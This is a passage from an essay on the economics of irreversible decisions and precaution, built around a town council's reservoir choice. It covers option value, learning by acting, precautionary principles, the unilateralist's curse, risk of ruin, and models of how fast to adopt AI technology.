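Smaller problems can add up, though. If the council has an even chance of learning the truth and delay costs 10, waiting is worth 38. If it is certain to learn the truth and delay costs 30, waiting is worth 42. If it has only an even chance of learning the truth and delay costs 30, waiting is worth 26, and the council should build.

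### When the option may disappear

Delay reduces some benefits gradually and eliminates others all at once. MichaelA gives examples of both. People who put off recruiting researchers to a problem lose years of work those researchers could have done before the problem was solved or a catastrophe made the work pointless. People who put off advising a government may miss the one moment when it is ready to change its policy.

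Suppose a neighbouring city may claim the river while the council waits. If the river stays available with probability *w*, waiting is worth 54*w*, which is more than the 28 from building now only if *w* is above about 0.52. A council that thinks it will probably lose the river should therefore build now.

The council may have a third choice, which is to buy the water rights without building anything. That would keep the river available and make waiting worth 54 again, so the council should be willing to pay up to 26 for the rights. It should also check whether the deadline is real, since a contractor who wants the work this year has a reason to invent one.

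### When later councils may choose badly

A council that waits leaves the decision to a later council, which may ignore what the town has learned. The later council might even do the opposite of what the evidence supports, for example by building only if the town is shrinking, to create construction jobs. The table shows how likely the later council must be to decide sensibly for waiting to be better than building now.

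| What a bad later council would do | Value of waiting for it | Chance of a sensible council needed |
|---|---|---|
| Build whatever the census shows | 22 | 0.19 |
| Refuse whatever the census shows | 0 | 0.52 |
| Build only if the town isn't growing | −32 | 0.70 |

The value of reversible actions also depends on the quality of later decisions. Eckerström Liedholm argues that reversibility matters more if our descendants will have better values or more knowledge than we do, because they will have good reasons for undoing what we did. It matters less if their values will be worse, since they may undo good changes for bad reasons.

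This argument is dangerous for anyone in power to rely on. Most councils think their judgement is better than that of the people who might replace them, and the previous council may have thought the same of this one. Later councillors may also disagree because they have learned something. If today's council mainly fears carelessness or corruption, it can pass a rule that the town will build if the next census counts more than 20,000 people. If its successors obey the rule, the town can use the census result without depending on their judgement.

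### When both choices are irreversible

Waiting can also do permanent harm. Suppose that without a reservoir, the town must pump so much groundwater that the ground compacts and can never hold as much water again. If that loss is 30, the value of waiting falls from 54 to 24, and the council should build a permanent dam to avoid the loss.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied pollution as a case where failing to act can be the irreversible step. If a town stops polluting a lake early enough, the trout may return after some years, but if it waits too long, a less desirable fish may have replaced them permanently. They argued that the prospect of learning more favours early control in such cases, because a town can resume polluting if it finds its controls were too strict, but may be unable to bring back the trout if they were too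 lax.

But the town can't get back the money it spent on the treatment plant. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs this kind of sunk cost against lasting damage in a numerical example. A country emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years, the country will learn whether each ton does $10 or $30 of harm a year from then on, and the two are equally likely. It can end its emissions for $2 billion, none of which it can recover, and the interest rate is 4 percent.

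Ending emissions now would cost $2 billion and prevent $2.5 billion of harm, so it passes a standard cost-benefit test. But waiting ten years would save the country $1.330 billion on average, in today's money, because it would then have only an even chance of having to pay the $2 billion. The extra pollution would cost $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, the extra pollution would cost $1.492 billion, and the country should act at once.

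More uncertainty favours waiting in this example. If the harm per ton will turn out to be either $0 or $40, the average is still $20, but waiting is now better by $506 million. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the harm turns out to be high, the country will want its emissions ended whether it acted early or waited. Waiting is valuable because the harm may turn out to be low, in which case the country would have regretted spending the money.

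The result also depends on how much of the cost the country can recover. If it could recover 90 percent of the $2 billion by dropping the policy after ten years, it should end emissions now, which would be worth $98 million more than waiting. The two options break even when the country can recover about 75 percent. A policy whose cost is mostly recoverable is therefore a good response to irreversible damage.

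Another review, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006), describes the opposite case. If a pollutant lasts for centuries and the equipment that controls it soon wears out, people can easily relax a policy that proves too strict, but they can't remove the pollution that a lax one allowed. They should then worry most about the chance that the pollution proves more harmful than expected.

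Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, develops the theory of this conflict between irreversible pollution and irreversible spending. According to Pindyck's review, Kolstad found that the balance depends on how quickly the pollutant and the equipment each decay, and on the expected benefit of cutting emissions. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, had reached a similar conclusion. If people may be unable to reduce an investment later, they should invest less at first. If they may be unable to increase it, they should invest more, and if they may be unable to do either, the best initial investment could be higher or lower.

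Irreversible damage also affects today's choice only if it might restrict people later. In a second study that Pindyck summarises, Kolstad added learning to a model of the climate and the economy, and found that only the sunk cost of cutting emissions mattered. Temperatures in the model changed so slowly that governments could always correct a mistake by emitting slightly less in later decades. They would regret the earlier emissions only if they came to want emissions below zero. In 2006, Pindyck found that hard to imagine in practice. Many plans for returning to 1.5 °C now depend on emissions below zero, so the restriction looks much more likely than it did.

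Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which a disaster may strike at any time and permanently reduce welfare to zero. In this model, people should pollute less if the probability of disaster rises steeply with the amount of pollution, but more if pollution doesn't affect it, because the disaster may come before the pollution harms them. Pindyck concluded that the research did not show whether governments should cut greenhouse gases sharply at once or move slowly. Studies that ignored catastrophes gave some support to moving slowly, while those that included them supported stricter policies but largely assumed the catastrophe instead of inferring it from evidence.

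Even the effect of greater uncertainty is disputed. Saphores and Carr find that when uncertainty about the environment is large enough, a country should curb its emissions immediately, the opposite of what happens in Pindyck's example. Their result depends on the type of uncertainty as well as its level, so a government needs to know more than the level to decide whether to wait.

### When people learn only by acting

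The irreversibility effect rests on the assumption that people will learn the same things whatever they do now. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, questioned that assumption. Graham-Tomasi illustrates their point with oil under a wilderness. People can find out how much is there only by exploring, which means developing part of the wilderness. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, argued that the value of learning can count in favour of development.

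Suppose the council no longer doubts the town's growth, but thinks there is a 0.4 chance that water in the new reservoir will breed toxic algae. The gains and losses are the same as before. If the only way to find out is to flood some land, waiting ten years is worth only 22, while building at once is worth 28.

A pilot may be better than either. Suppose the council can first flood a side valley one-tenth the size of the whole scheme, with a tenth of the gain or loss. This is worth 2.8. If the pilot shows whether the algae will grow, the council builds the remaining nine-tenths ten years later only if the water is safe. The total is then

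2.8 + 0.9 × 54 = 51.4.

If the algae would grow only in a full-sized reservoir, the pilot reveals nothing. The council builds the rest anyway, and the total is

2.8 + 0.9 × 22 = 22.6.

So a pilot that can't detect the harm is worse than building the whole reservoir at once. If we would learn the answer without a pilot, waiting is slightly better than running one (54 versus 51.4).

The size of a pilot matters if a larger one is more likely to reveal the truth. Suppose that flooding a fraction *x* of the land reveals it with probability *x*. The scheme is then worth

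28*x* + (1 − *x*)(22 + 32*x*) = 22 + 38*x* − 32*x*².

A one-tenth pilot is worth about 25.5, less than the full reservoir. Any pilot larger than about 19 percent of full size is worth more than the full reservoir, and the best size is about 59 percent, which is worth 33.3. A council that wants to keep its trial small may therefore spend ten years on a pilot and learn too little from it.

Harm often depends on scale. A lake may clear after a small spill but not a large one, and a new kind of money can look harmless in one village but cause a banking crisis when a whole country uses it. In such cases, running a pilot can lead to a worse decision than running none. Suppose the chance of toxic algae is 0.6 instead of 0.4. Building then has an expected value of −8, so the council should leave the valley alone. If it instead runs a one-tenth pilot that is too small to reveal the algae, takes the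 clean result as proof of safety and builds the rest, the whole scheme has an expected value of −11.6.

People must also be able to contain a pilot. Releasing two dozen rabbits would have been a poor way to test whether rabbits suited Australia, because they could have bred and spread. For genetic changes to wild animals, Eckerström Liedholm recommends laboratory work and many small experiments, perhaps in mesocosms, which are small, enclosed, semi-natural environments. MichaelA notes that a pilot can show how reversible the full action would be. For example, a council that drains the side valley after the trial will learn what draining the main one might cost.

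Learning by acting can favour the safer action as well as the riskier one. Kelly and Kolstad, whose work Pindyck summarises, showed that a government may have reason to emit more greenhouse gas now, because a higher concentration reveals more about how much harm the gas does. But Sweder van Wijnbergen and Tim Willems, in *Optimal learning on climate change* (2015), argue that even someone who doubts that people cause global warming should want to cut emissions to find out whether they do. Raising emissions would also be informative, but harder to reverse.

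### The general conditions

Larry Epstein, in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980), gave a general test for whether the prospect of learning should make people do less now. Mäler sets out a proof. Let *x* be how much of a change people make now, and let *b* be the probabilities they will assign to the states of the world after hearing the news. *J*(*x*, *b*) is the highest total benefit they can then expect, given *x*. Its slope, ∂*J*/∂*x*, is how much that total would rise if they had done slightly more at first.

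Epstein's result assumes that *J* is differentiable and concave in *x*, which means that each further unit of the change adds no more to *J* than the one before.

- If the slope is a concave function of *b*, people who expect better information should do less now, or at least no more.
- If the slope is a convex function of *b*, they should do more now, or at least no less.
- If it is neither, the test gives no answer.

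One source of information is better than another here if it would be at least as useful to every decision-maker, whatever their aims.

The test works because better information spreads beliefs out without changing their average. A council that now puts the probability of the town growing at 0.6 expects full information to move that probability to 1 in six cases out of ten and to 0 in the other four. Spreading beliefs out never raises the average of a concave function of them and never lowers the average of a convex one.

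For example, suppose that one more flooded hectare would gain the town 1 in the second period if the town grows and lose it 1 if it doesn't. A council that expects no news will flood the hectare in the second period anyway, for an expected gain of 0.2, so flooding it early doesn't reduce later benefits. A council that expects full news would flood it later only if the town is growing. Flooding it early would bring a 0.4 chance of being stuck with a loss of 1, so the prospect of news lowers the value of early flooding by 0.4.

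In that example, the first period's flooding affects the second period only by limiting the council's options. The slope is then concave in beliefs, which is why the irreversibility effect holds under Mäler's conditions. The effect can fail if what people do now also changes how much they will gain from later choices. Epstein's test is sufficient but not necessary, so people who expect to learn may have reason to do less even where the test is inconclusive. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2007) looks for conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, including when benefits don't divide neatly between the periods.

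Attitudes to risk can also reverse the effect. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), modelled a society whose consumption adds to a pollutant that may or may not prove harmful. The society learns more about the harm before it decides how much to consume in the second period. They found that the prospect of learning leads it to consume less at first only if its prudence is at least twice its risk aversion:

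−*u*‴/*u*″ ≥ 2 × (−*u*″/*u*′).

Here *u* is the benefit of consumption, and *u*′, *u*″ and *u*‴ are its first three derivatives. Risk aversion, on the right, measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as people consume more. Prudence, on the left, measures how strongly they want to save when the future becomes riskier. Economists often assume that doubling consumption always divides the value of an extra unit by 2^γ, where the constant γ is called relative risk aversion. The condition then holds exactly when γ is at most 1.

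A village with 100 sacks of grain shows why γ matters. The villagers eat some of the grain this year and plant the rest, and they care equally about both years. One of their two fields will flood, and each is equally likely to. A planted sack yields four sacks in the dry field and half a sack in the flooded one. Without a forecast, the villagers do best to plant both fields equally, which yields 2.25 sacks per sack planted. If they expect a perfect forecast before planting, they can count on four.

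| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Grain set aside with no forecast | Grain set aside with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 sacks | 80 sacks |
| 2 | 40 sacks | 33 sacks |

The forecast gives the villagers a reason to save more, because each sack set aside will be more productive, and a reason to save less, because they will be better fed next year. The second reason is stronger when γ is above 1, as economists usually assume. In that case, people who expect to cope better later have less reason to make sacrifices now.

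The villagers can plant however they like after the forecast, so nothing in this example is irreversible. A society that can't remove its past pollution has a separate reason to consume less at first. When γ is above 1, the two effects oppose each other, and either can be larger.

### Adopting a powerful technology

Two recent models apply these ideas to technologies such as generative AI, which may bring large gains to many industries and also do serious harm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time. If the danger proves real, some of the industries that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one.

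They find that society should adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later, as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe. Firms that don't bear all the harm they cause will adopt it too quickly. Regulating every industry alike helps but is generally not enough to produce the best pattern of adoption.

Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. If regulators discover harms by seeing the technology in use, slower adoption also slows learning. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because regulators can then discover problems and respond sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if industries can stop using the technology when it proves harmful.

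A much simpler model than either shows how far this one assumption can change the answer. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a technology is dangerous. If the whole economy adopts it early, it gains 1 in the first few years. After that, a safe technology brings a further gain of 10 and a dangerous one a loss of 30. Industries that adopted it early can't go back. If the truth comes out after those first years whatever anyone does, and a share *x* of the economy has adopted early, the expected value is

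*x* + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30*x* = 8 − 5*x*,

so nobody should adopt early.

Now suppose that the truth comes out only with probability *x*, because people learn from use. If it stays hidden, the rest of the economy adopts the technology anyway, since its expected value is still positive, at 2. The total is then

2 + 7*x* − 6*x*²,

which is highest when about 58 percent of the economy adopts early. The table also gives the results if early adopters who learn of the danger can withdraw at a loss of 6 instead of 30.

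| How people learn | Loss to early adopters who learn of the danger | No early adoption | 60% adopt early | All adopt early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With time | 30 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| From use | 30 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| With time | 6 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| From use | 6 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 |

If people learn as time passes, waiting is best whether adoption is irreversible or withdrawal is cheap, though only by a small margin when withdrawal is cheap. If they learn from use, most of the economy should adopt early when adoption is irreversible, and all of it should when withdrawal is cheap.

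The example also helps explain a surprising result in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Suppose the later gain and the later loss both double, to 20 and 60, while the early gain stays at 1. If people learn with time, adopting early throughout the economy then produces a net loss of 11 instead of 5, because industries that can't go back have more to lose and the early gain is no larger.

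Both kinds of learning probably occur with any real technology. Before anyone sells a program, laboratory tests may reveal that it gives dangerous instructions, but they may not reveal what happens to schools after pupils have used it for homework for ten years. Gans's argument is more convincing for harms that emerge only with use, provided that the damage appears early in some places and regulators can still limit it elsewhere. If the first clear sign of danger is a disaster that affects everyone, society learns from use only when it is too late to withdraw the technology easily.

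## From option value to a rule of precaution

A council can estimate the chance of a mistake, the reversal loss and the delay cost for each proposal, and wait only when waiting comes out better. It could also adopt a standing rule, such as putting off any large change that it would struggle to undo. If its estimates were always right, the rule could never improve a decision and would sometimes make the council wait when it should build. Anyone who recommends a rule therefore has to show that case-by-case judgement goes wrong in some way.

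### Precautionary principles

The best-known rule of precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle opposes delay in protecting something, so precaution usually means waiting when a council is considering flooding a valley, but acting before the evidence is complete when its factories are polluting a lake.

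The principle requires little. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, a government that does nothing about a threat still complies fully, as long as it doesn't give uncertainty as its excuse.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed a more definite rule called the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The American judge Richard Posner reasoned this way about climate change. He thought modest cuts in emissions now would make it cheaper to slow or stop the warming later, if necessary. Sunstein has since described the principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

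The principle doesn't set the size of the premium, which Sunstein says depends on the details. In the valley example, building at once was worth 28 and waiting was worth 54, so the council should pay at most 26 to keep its choice open. To calculate that limit, the council has to make the estimates that a rule might have let it avoid.

Sunstein also limits the principle to serious harms, since losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special caution. Another limit is that precautions can themselves cause irreversible harm. American courts usually halted projects that lacked a proper environmental review, but they made an exception where closing a logging road would have let an infection spread by keeping foresters from removing diseased trees.

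Later generations will probably be richer and know more than people do now. They may handle some problems better, and expensive precautions today could leave them with less to spend. The cost of keeping options open may also fall on people who can't afford it, as when a poor country has to go without cheap fuel. Flexibility is also sometimes dangerous. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would choose badly when he heard the Sirens. Sunstein calls the benefit of giving up a choice in this way "precommitment value".

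Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can make a precautionary principle both clear and plausible. They examine a version that scientists and activists drafted at the Wingspread conference in 1998, which calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. This version leaves open who must take the measures and pay for them, and whether a little weedkiller in a kitchen garden counts as a threat. It also sets no limit on how many precautions to take, though people can nearly always think of one more.

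Each repair they try to make to the principle creates a new problem. If only well-evidenced threats count, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. If the measures must be cost-effective, somebody has to carry out the cost-benefit analysis that the principle was supposed to replace. They suspect that the principle is plausible only because it is vague. They allow that vagueness may help when people use the principle to express shared commitments, but a vague principle can't settle a council's decision about a dam.

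In *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, Persson (2016) argues that critics expect the wrong thing of the principle. He reads it as a list of circumstances that justify more precaution than a cost-benefit analysis would recommend, but it doesn't specify what that precaution should be. Irreversibility counts only when the loss is also severe and the thing lost is irreplaceable. Crushing a boulder for gravel is irreversible but harmless, and ridding the world of a great evil is better if it is permanent.

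Persson also lists cases where acting in time matters at least as much as being right. Regulators waited for conclusive evidence against benzene, asbestos and leaded petrol while people went on breathing them. Scientists have good reason to avoid false alarms, but a government may do more harm by overlooking a real danger. A council can use his list to decide when to look harder. He deliberately leaves it to the people affected to decide how severe a loss must be, so the charge of vagueness is still partly right.

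### Where judgement goes wrong

One argument for a rule is that people are overconfident. In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, Schubert and Garfinkel argue that people tend to imagine a few ways the future might go and treat them as nearly the only ones. They then underestimate how many options a decision will remove, because some of those options lead to situations they haven't thought of.

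Suppose the chance that the reservoir is a mistake is really 0.4, but the council believes it is 0.1. On the council's figures, building is worth 82 and waiting 81, so it builds, even though waiting is really worth 26 more than building. If the chance really is 0.1, a rule that made the council wait would leave it only 1 worse off. So the rule is worth having if the council is overconfident in this way more than about 4 percent of the time.

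The result depends on the loss from delay being small. If building late loses 30 instead of 10, the rule gains 14 when the council is overconfident and loses 19 when it isn't. The council would then have to be overconfident in nearly six cases out of ten to justify the rule. An opponent of the dam may also be much too sure that it will be a disaster, and a rule in favour of waiting doesn't correct that. The argument therefore supports a presumption in favour of waiting only where delay causes little loss.

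Schubert and Garfinkel add that the choices people can't easily take back tend to be the ones they know least about. A movement that had already made such a choice would still be bound by it, so the choices still open to it are mostly ones it hasn't tried. People can sometimes learn from others who have made the same choice. Someone thinking of leaving a well-paid job for a university can ask people who have done it, and a council can visit towns that already have dams. The presumption should therefore be weaker for changes that others have made in similar conditions.

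Judgement can also get worse after people commit themselves. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before going ahead. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that when an agency starts without an adequate study, courts should count as a harm the added risk to the environment when officials decide without analysing the likely effects. Officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to abandon one that has barely begun, so a late study may change nothing. This is a good reason to require the study before construction starts.

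The case for a rule is different when many people can each make the decision for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose twenty people know about a surprise party, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly concluding that the guest of honour ought to hear about it. If they judge independently and act on their own conclusions, the chance that somebody spoils the surprise is

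1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

With five people, it would be 0.41. This can happen even if nobody is unusually careless, because the most mistaken person makes the decision.

Irreversibility makes the unilateralist's curse worse, since the other nineteen can't make the guest forget. If they could easily undo the act, one person's error would matter much less. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a "principle of conformity", under which members discuss the decision or defer to the group instead of acting alone.

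That is not quite a preference for delay, because if any one of twenty councillors could veto a good reservoir, the chance of a mistaken veto would be 88 percent by the same calculation. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that a veto is easy to reverse if the offer stands, which is some reason to fear hasty action more than hasty refusal. But the site may not stay available. Many large changes also need the cooperation of too many people for the curse to apply. For example, one organisation would struggle to make a whole movement grow if the rest resisted.

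### Ruin and repetition

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would apply the principle only where there is a risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which a system can't recover. A gambler who loses some of his money may win it back, but one who loses everything can't place another bet. The paper is concerned with ruin on the largest scale, such as human extinction.

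If someone takes a risk of ruin with probability *p* on *n* separate occasions, the chance that it ruins them at some point is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A risk of 0.1 percent on each occasion becomes a cumulative risk of about 10 percent after a hundred occasions, 63 percent after a thousand and more than 99 percent after five thousand. A person who judged each occasion separately might accept every one, because the reasons that made the first seem acceptable would also apply to the rest.

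The arithmetic of repeated risk shows that someone who would accept the same risk again on the same grounds should evaluate the whole policy of accepting it, just as a council that expects many applications to drain parts of a marsh should consider the whole marsh. It doesn't support the stronger conclusion of Taleb and colleagues that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. A 0.1 percent risk that people take only once remains a 0.1 percent risk. If they start at 0.1 percent and halve the risk each time they take it, the total never reaches 0.2 percent.

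They also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But if waiting also carries some tiny chance of ruin, both choices have an infinite expected loss, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either one. Neil Manson, whose work Turner and Hartzell extend, raised a similar objection to rules against merely possible catastrophes. He argued that, for all anyone knows, the precaution itself might cause a catastrophe. He compared this to a standard reply to Pascal's wager, that there might be a god who punishes people for believing just to be on the safe side.

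Treating ruin as an extremely large but finite loss avoids the difficulty, because a 0.2 percent chance of ruin is then twice as bad as a 0.1 percent chance. Insurers do something like this. Persson cites a description that says they maximise expected money unless a decision could bankrupt them. But no insurer can remove every chance of bankruptcy, and European Union law requires them to hold enough capital to survive all but about one year in two hundred.

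Taleb and colleagues usefully distinguish harm that stays local from harm that can spread through a whole system. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because an accident would be terrible but confined. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because the plants can crossbreed with wild ones and farmers grow single varieties over vast areas. They compare promoting the crops as a remedy for hunger with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

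This last step is weak because evidence that a gene spreads widely is not evidence that it will cause ruin. If the chance of global ruin from a particular crop is far smaller than they assume, the comparison with Russian roulette fails, and the calculation should include the harm that delay does to people who go without the crop.

Waiting may also fail to preserve an option when the decision comes up repeatedly. Suppose that each year a council might flood the valley, and that no council can restore it. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that if the yearly chance of such a step never falls below some positive minimum, somebody will almost certainly take it eventually. At 2 percent a year, the chance that the valley has been flooded is about 50 percent after 34 years and 87 percent after a century. They expect many social movements to grow large or become political for the same reason.

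Each council that waits only passes the choice to the next, though it may believe it has kept the choice open. This does no harm if later councils flood the valley only when the evidence supports it, but one of them may do so carelessly. To reduce this risk, today's council has to lower the annual chance of flooding, for example by requiring two successive councils to agree. Cutting it from 2 percent to 0.2 percent reduces the chance of flooding within a century from 87 to 18 percent. The council gives up some flexibility in exchange, which is an example of Sunstein's precommitment value.

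Schubert and Garfinkel's conclusion holds only if the chance of taking a step stays above some minimum and there is plenty of time. They quote a version of Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. A movement that dissolves in ten years may never take a step that it would almost certainly have taken in a thousand.

### Paralysis and the status quo

A rule against every possible irreversible harm would forbid everything, as Armstrong said of a robot that would never kick a bucket. Even staying still would break the rule. Taleb and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that their principle would stop people from crossing the road. They argue that the harm from one pedestrian's death is limited and doesn't spread, and that the death may even make others more careful. They also think everyday acts carry practically no risk of ruin, because the Earth has survived trillions of small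 natural variations.

This reply works, but it leaves most large decisions outside their principle. A town's reservoir can't end civilisation, so they would have the council use ordinary methods. Sunstein's principle applies to the valley, but the council would have to work out the premium. Under either principle, the council would still need to estimate something to settle an ordinary large change.

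A preference for delay may also be a preference for whatever already exists. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord discussed this in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper about whether people should use technology to raise human intelligence. In an experiment they describe, researchers gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate and then offered to swap it for the other. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had, though few can have strongly preferred it beforehand.

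Their test applies to anything that people could increase or decrease. Someone who thinks an increase and a decrease would both be bad should explain why the present level happens to be about the best. Someone who can't may be showing status quo bias. For example, a councillor who opposes both flooding another hundred hectares and draining a hundred should be able to explain what is so good about the present shoreline.

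The cost of reversal can be a good explanation, since restoring land may cost more than it gains. Bostrom and Ord therefore proposed a second test that takes such costs into account. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove is about to lower everyone's intelligence slightly, and doctors can offset it with a safe, permanent treatment. Most people would want the treatment. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before the poison. If people wouldn't then pay to undo the treatment, they accept the higher level of intelligence, and it is hard to see why they should have refused the treatment if there had been no poison.

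Someone who wants to wait can also answer that the present level may be wrong but people will soon know more. The valley council can give this answer honestly if it can name what it expects to learn, when it will know, and which finding would lead it to build. If councillors ask for another ten years after every census, whatever it shows, they are probably just attached to the valley as it is. They may have good reasons for that attachment, but those are reasons for keeping the valley, and the council should weigh them openly against the town's need for water.

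### Counting the same loss twice

Caution can also enter as a penalty in the estimate. A simple version gives each action the score

EV − λ*R*,

where EV is its expected value, *R* is the cost of reversing it, and λ sets how much weight the cost receives. The trouble is that a complete expected value already includes what happens after a mistake.

Suppose the council could take down the dam with a reversal loss of 10. Building now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, slightly more than the 54 from waiting, so the council should build. If it also subtracts 0.4 × 10 as a penalty for irreversibility, it counts the same loss twice, and the score for building falls to 52, so it waits.

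The penalty would be correct if the estimate had left out the loss from mistakes. Such an estimate would value building at 60, and subtracting 0.4 × 10 would give 56. In that case λ is the probability of a mistake, and *R* has to be the whole reversal loss, including harm in the meantime.

Schubert and Garfinkel avoid double counting from the other direction. They start with what they call core expected value, which assumes that nobody ever switches back, and then add a single bonus if the action is reversible. For the dam, the core expected value is 28. Being able to remove the dam saves 70 if it proves a mistake, so the bonus is 0.4 × 70 = 28 and the total is again 56.

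A fixed λ also penalises permanent changes that hardly anyone will regret, such as eradicating smallpox. If reversal is impossible, *R* is infinite and any positive λ rules out the action, which brings back the paralysis. Someone could still defend a penalty as a correction for overconfidence, but λ should then depend on how wrong the council's past estimates have been, and shrink as its record improves.

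### When nobody knows the long-run effects

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes about effective altruism, has argued that people who want to do good impartially, for everyone and for all time, can't justifiably prefer one action to another on the basis of its consequences. They are clueless about the long-run effects, which may be far larger than the ones they can foresee. For example, a charity that hands out mosquito nets saves children from malaria. Those children will have descendants, and their country's population, politics and technology will differ for centuries. Nobody knows whether those differences will be good or bad overall.

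Assuming that the unknown effects cancel out, as Hobson did for small movements and hurricanes, doesn't obviously help. Saving many lives pushes a society in some direction, and people can give reasons to expect both good and harm, with no clear way to weigh them against each other.

One response is to prefer actions that people can stop or undo, which seems wise if some well-meant actions are going to turn out badly. The charity can stop handing out nets, but a laboratory can't take back a dangerous discovery once it has published it. This approach only requires people to judge how hard it would be to change course, not to predict the far future in detail.

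The argument from option value works well for two actions that differ only in whether people can undo them. If people can undo one without loss, and will do so only when that is an improvement, then it is at least as good as the other whatever the probabilities are. Real choices are seldom like that. Suppose the unknown long-run difference between funding nets and funding a laboratory could be anything from 100 in favour of the nets to 100 in favour of the laboratory, and that reversibility adds 5 to the value of the nets. The range then runs from 105 in favour of the nets to 95 in favour of the laboratory, so someone who was clueless about which is better still is.

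The ability to reverse a decision is also worth nothing to people who never find out that they should reverse it. Schubert and Garfinkel make this point about uncertainty so radical that nobody can reduce it. If mosquitoes become resistant to the insecticide on the nets, the charity may notice and change the insecticide. If the nets somehow lead to a war in three hundred years, nobody will trace the war to the nets, and ending the supply then would be centuries too late, because it couldn't undo the saving of lives that led to the war.

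The proposal therefore helps with effects that people can't foresee now but will recognise while they can still do something about them. Such effects exist, and there may be many of them, but DiGiovanni's argument is mainly about other effects. He also argues that rules of thumb about which actions tend to be good don't solve the problem, because trusting such a rule requires some view of how things turn out in the long run. A preference for reversible actions is easier to defend as a way of choosing between projects that already look good on their foreseeable effects, since being easy to cancel doesn't make a useless project worth funding.

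### Delaying, shrinking, staging and paying

Delay is only one possible precaution. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from a risky activity, making the harm less likely, making it smaller, and preparing to repair it. A council worried about a large change can likewise delay it, shrink it, carry it out in stages, or pay to make it easier to reverse.

Suppose a full reservoir has a 0.6 probability of success, and would gain the town 100 if it succeeds and lose it 160 if it fails. A reservoir half the size would gain 50 or lose only 40. The council could also build the full reservoir and spend an extra 15 to make the dam removable, which would cut the loss from a failure to 20 if the council discovered the failure in time. The table shows the expected value of each choice in four situations.

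| | Build it all now | Wait, then build all or nothing | Build half and stop | Build half, then decide | Build it all, removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth emerges with time, and delay costs 10 | −4 | 54 | 14 | 41 | 37 |
| The truth never emerges in time | −4 | 0 | 14 | 14 | −19 |
| The truth emerges only if the council builds something | −4 | 0 | 14 | 41 | 37 |
| The truth emerges with time, and delay costs 50 | −4 | 30 | 14 | 29 | 37 |

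If the council builds half in the first situation, for example, it gains 50 from a success and another 45 from adding the rest late, and loses 40 from a failure. The expected gain is 0.6 × 95 − 0.4 × 40 = 41. Waiting does better there because the council will learn the truth anyway and the town loses little in the meantime. A delay should come with a date and a list of what the council expects to know by then. Otherwise it may become a refusal that nobody has justified.

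When waiting won't bring useful information, shrinking the change is better than delaying it if the harm rises faster than the benefit, as it does here. Taleb and colleagues observe that a fall of ten metres injures a person far more than ten times as much as a fall of one metre. They also recommend barriers that keep harm from spreading, so that separate projects don't become one large one. But a smaller change doesn't help when the harm doesn't depend on size. For example, releasing twelve rabbits in Australia instead of twenty-four might have made no difference.

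Staging is the best response when people learn by acting, provided that the early stages can reveal the harm. Each stage should also be useful if the council stops there, as the first three small power stations were in the earlier example. Otherwise, as Breyer worried, officials who have built half of a project that is useless until finished will find it very hard not to build the rest.

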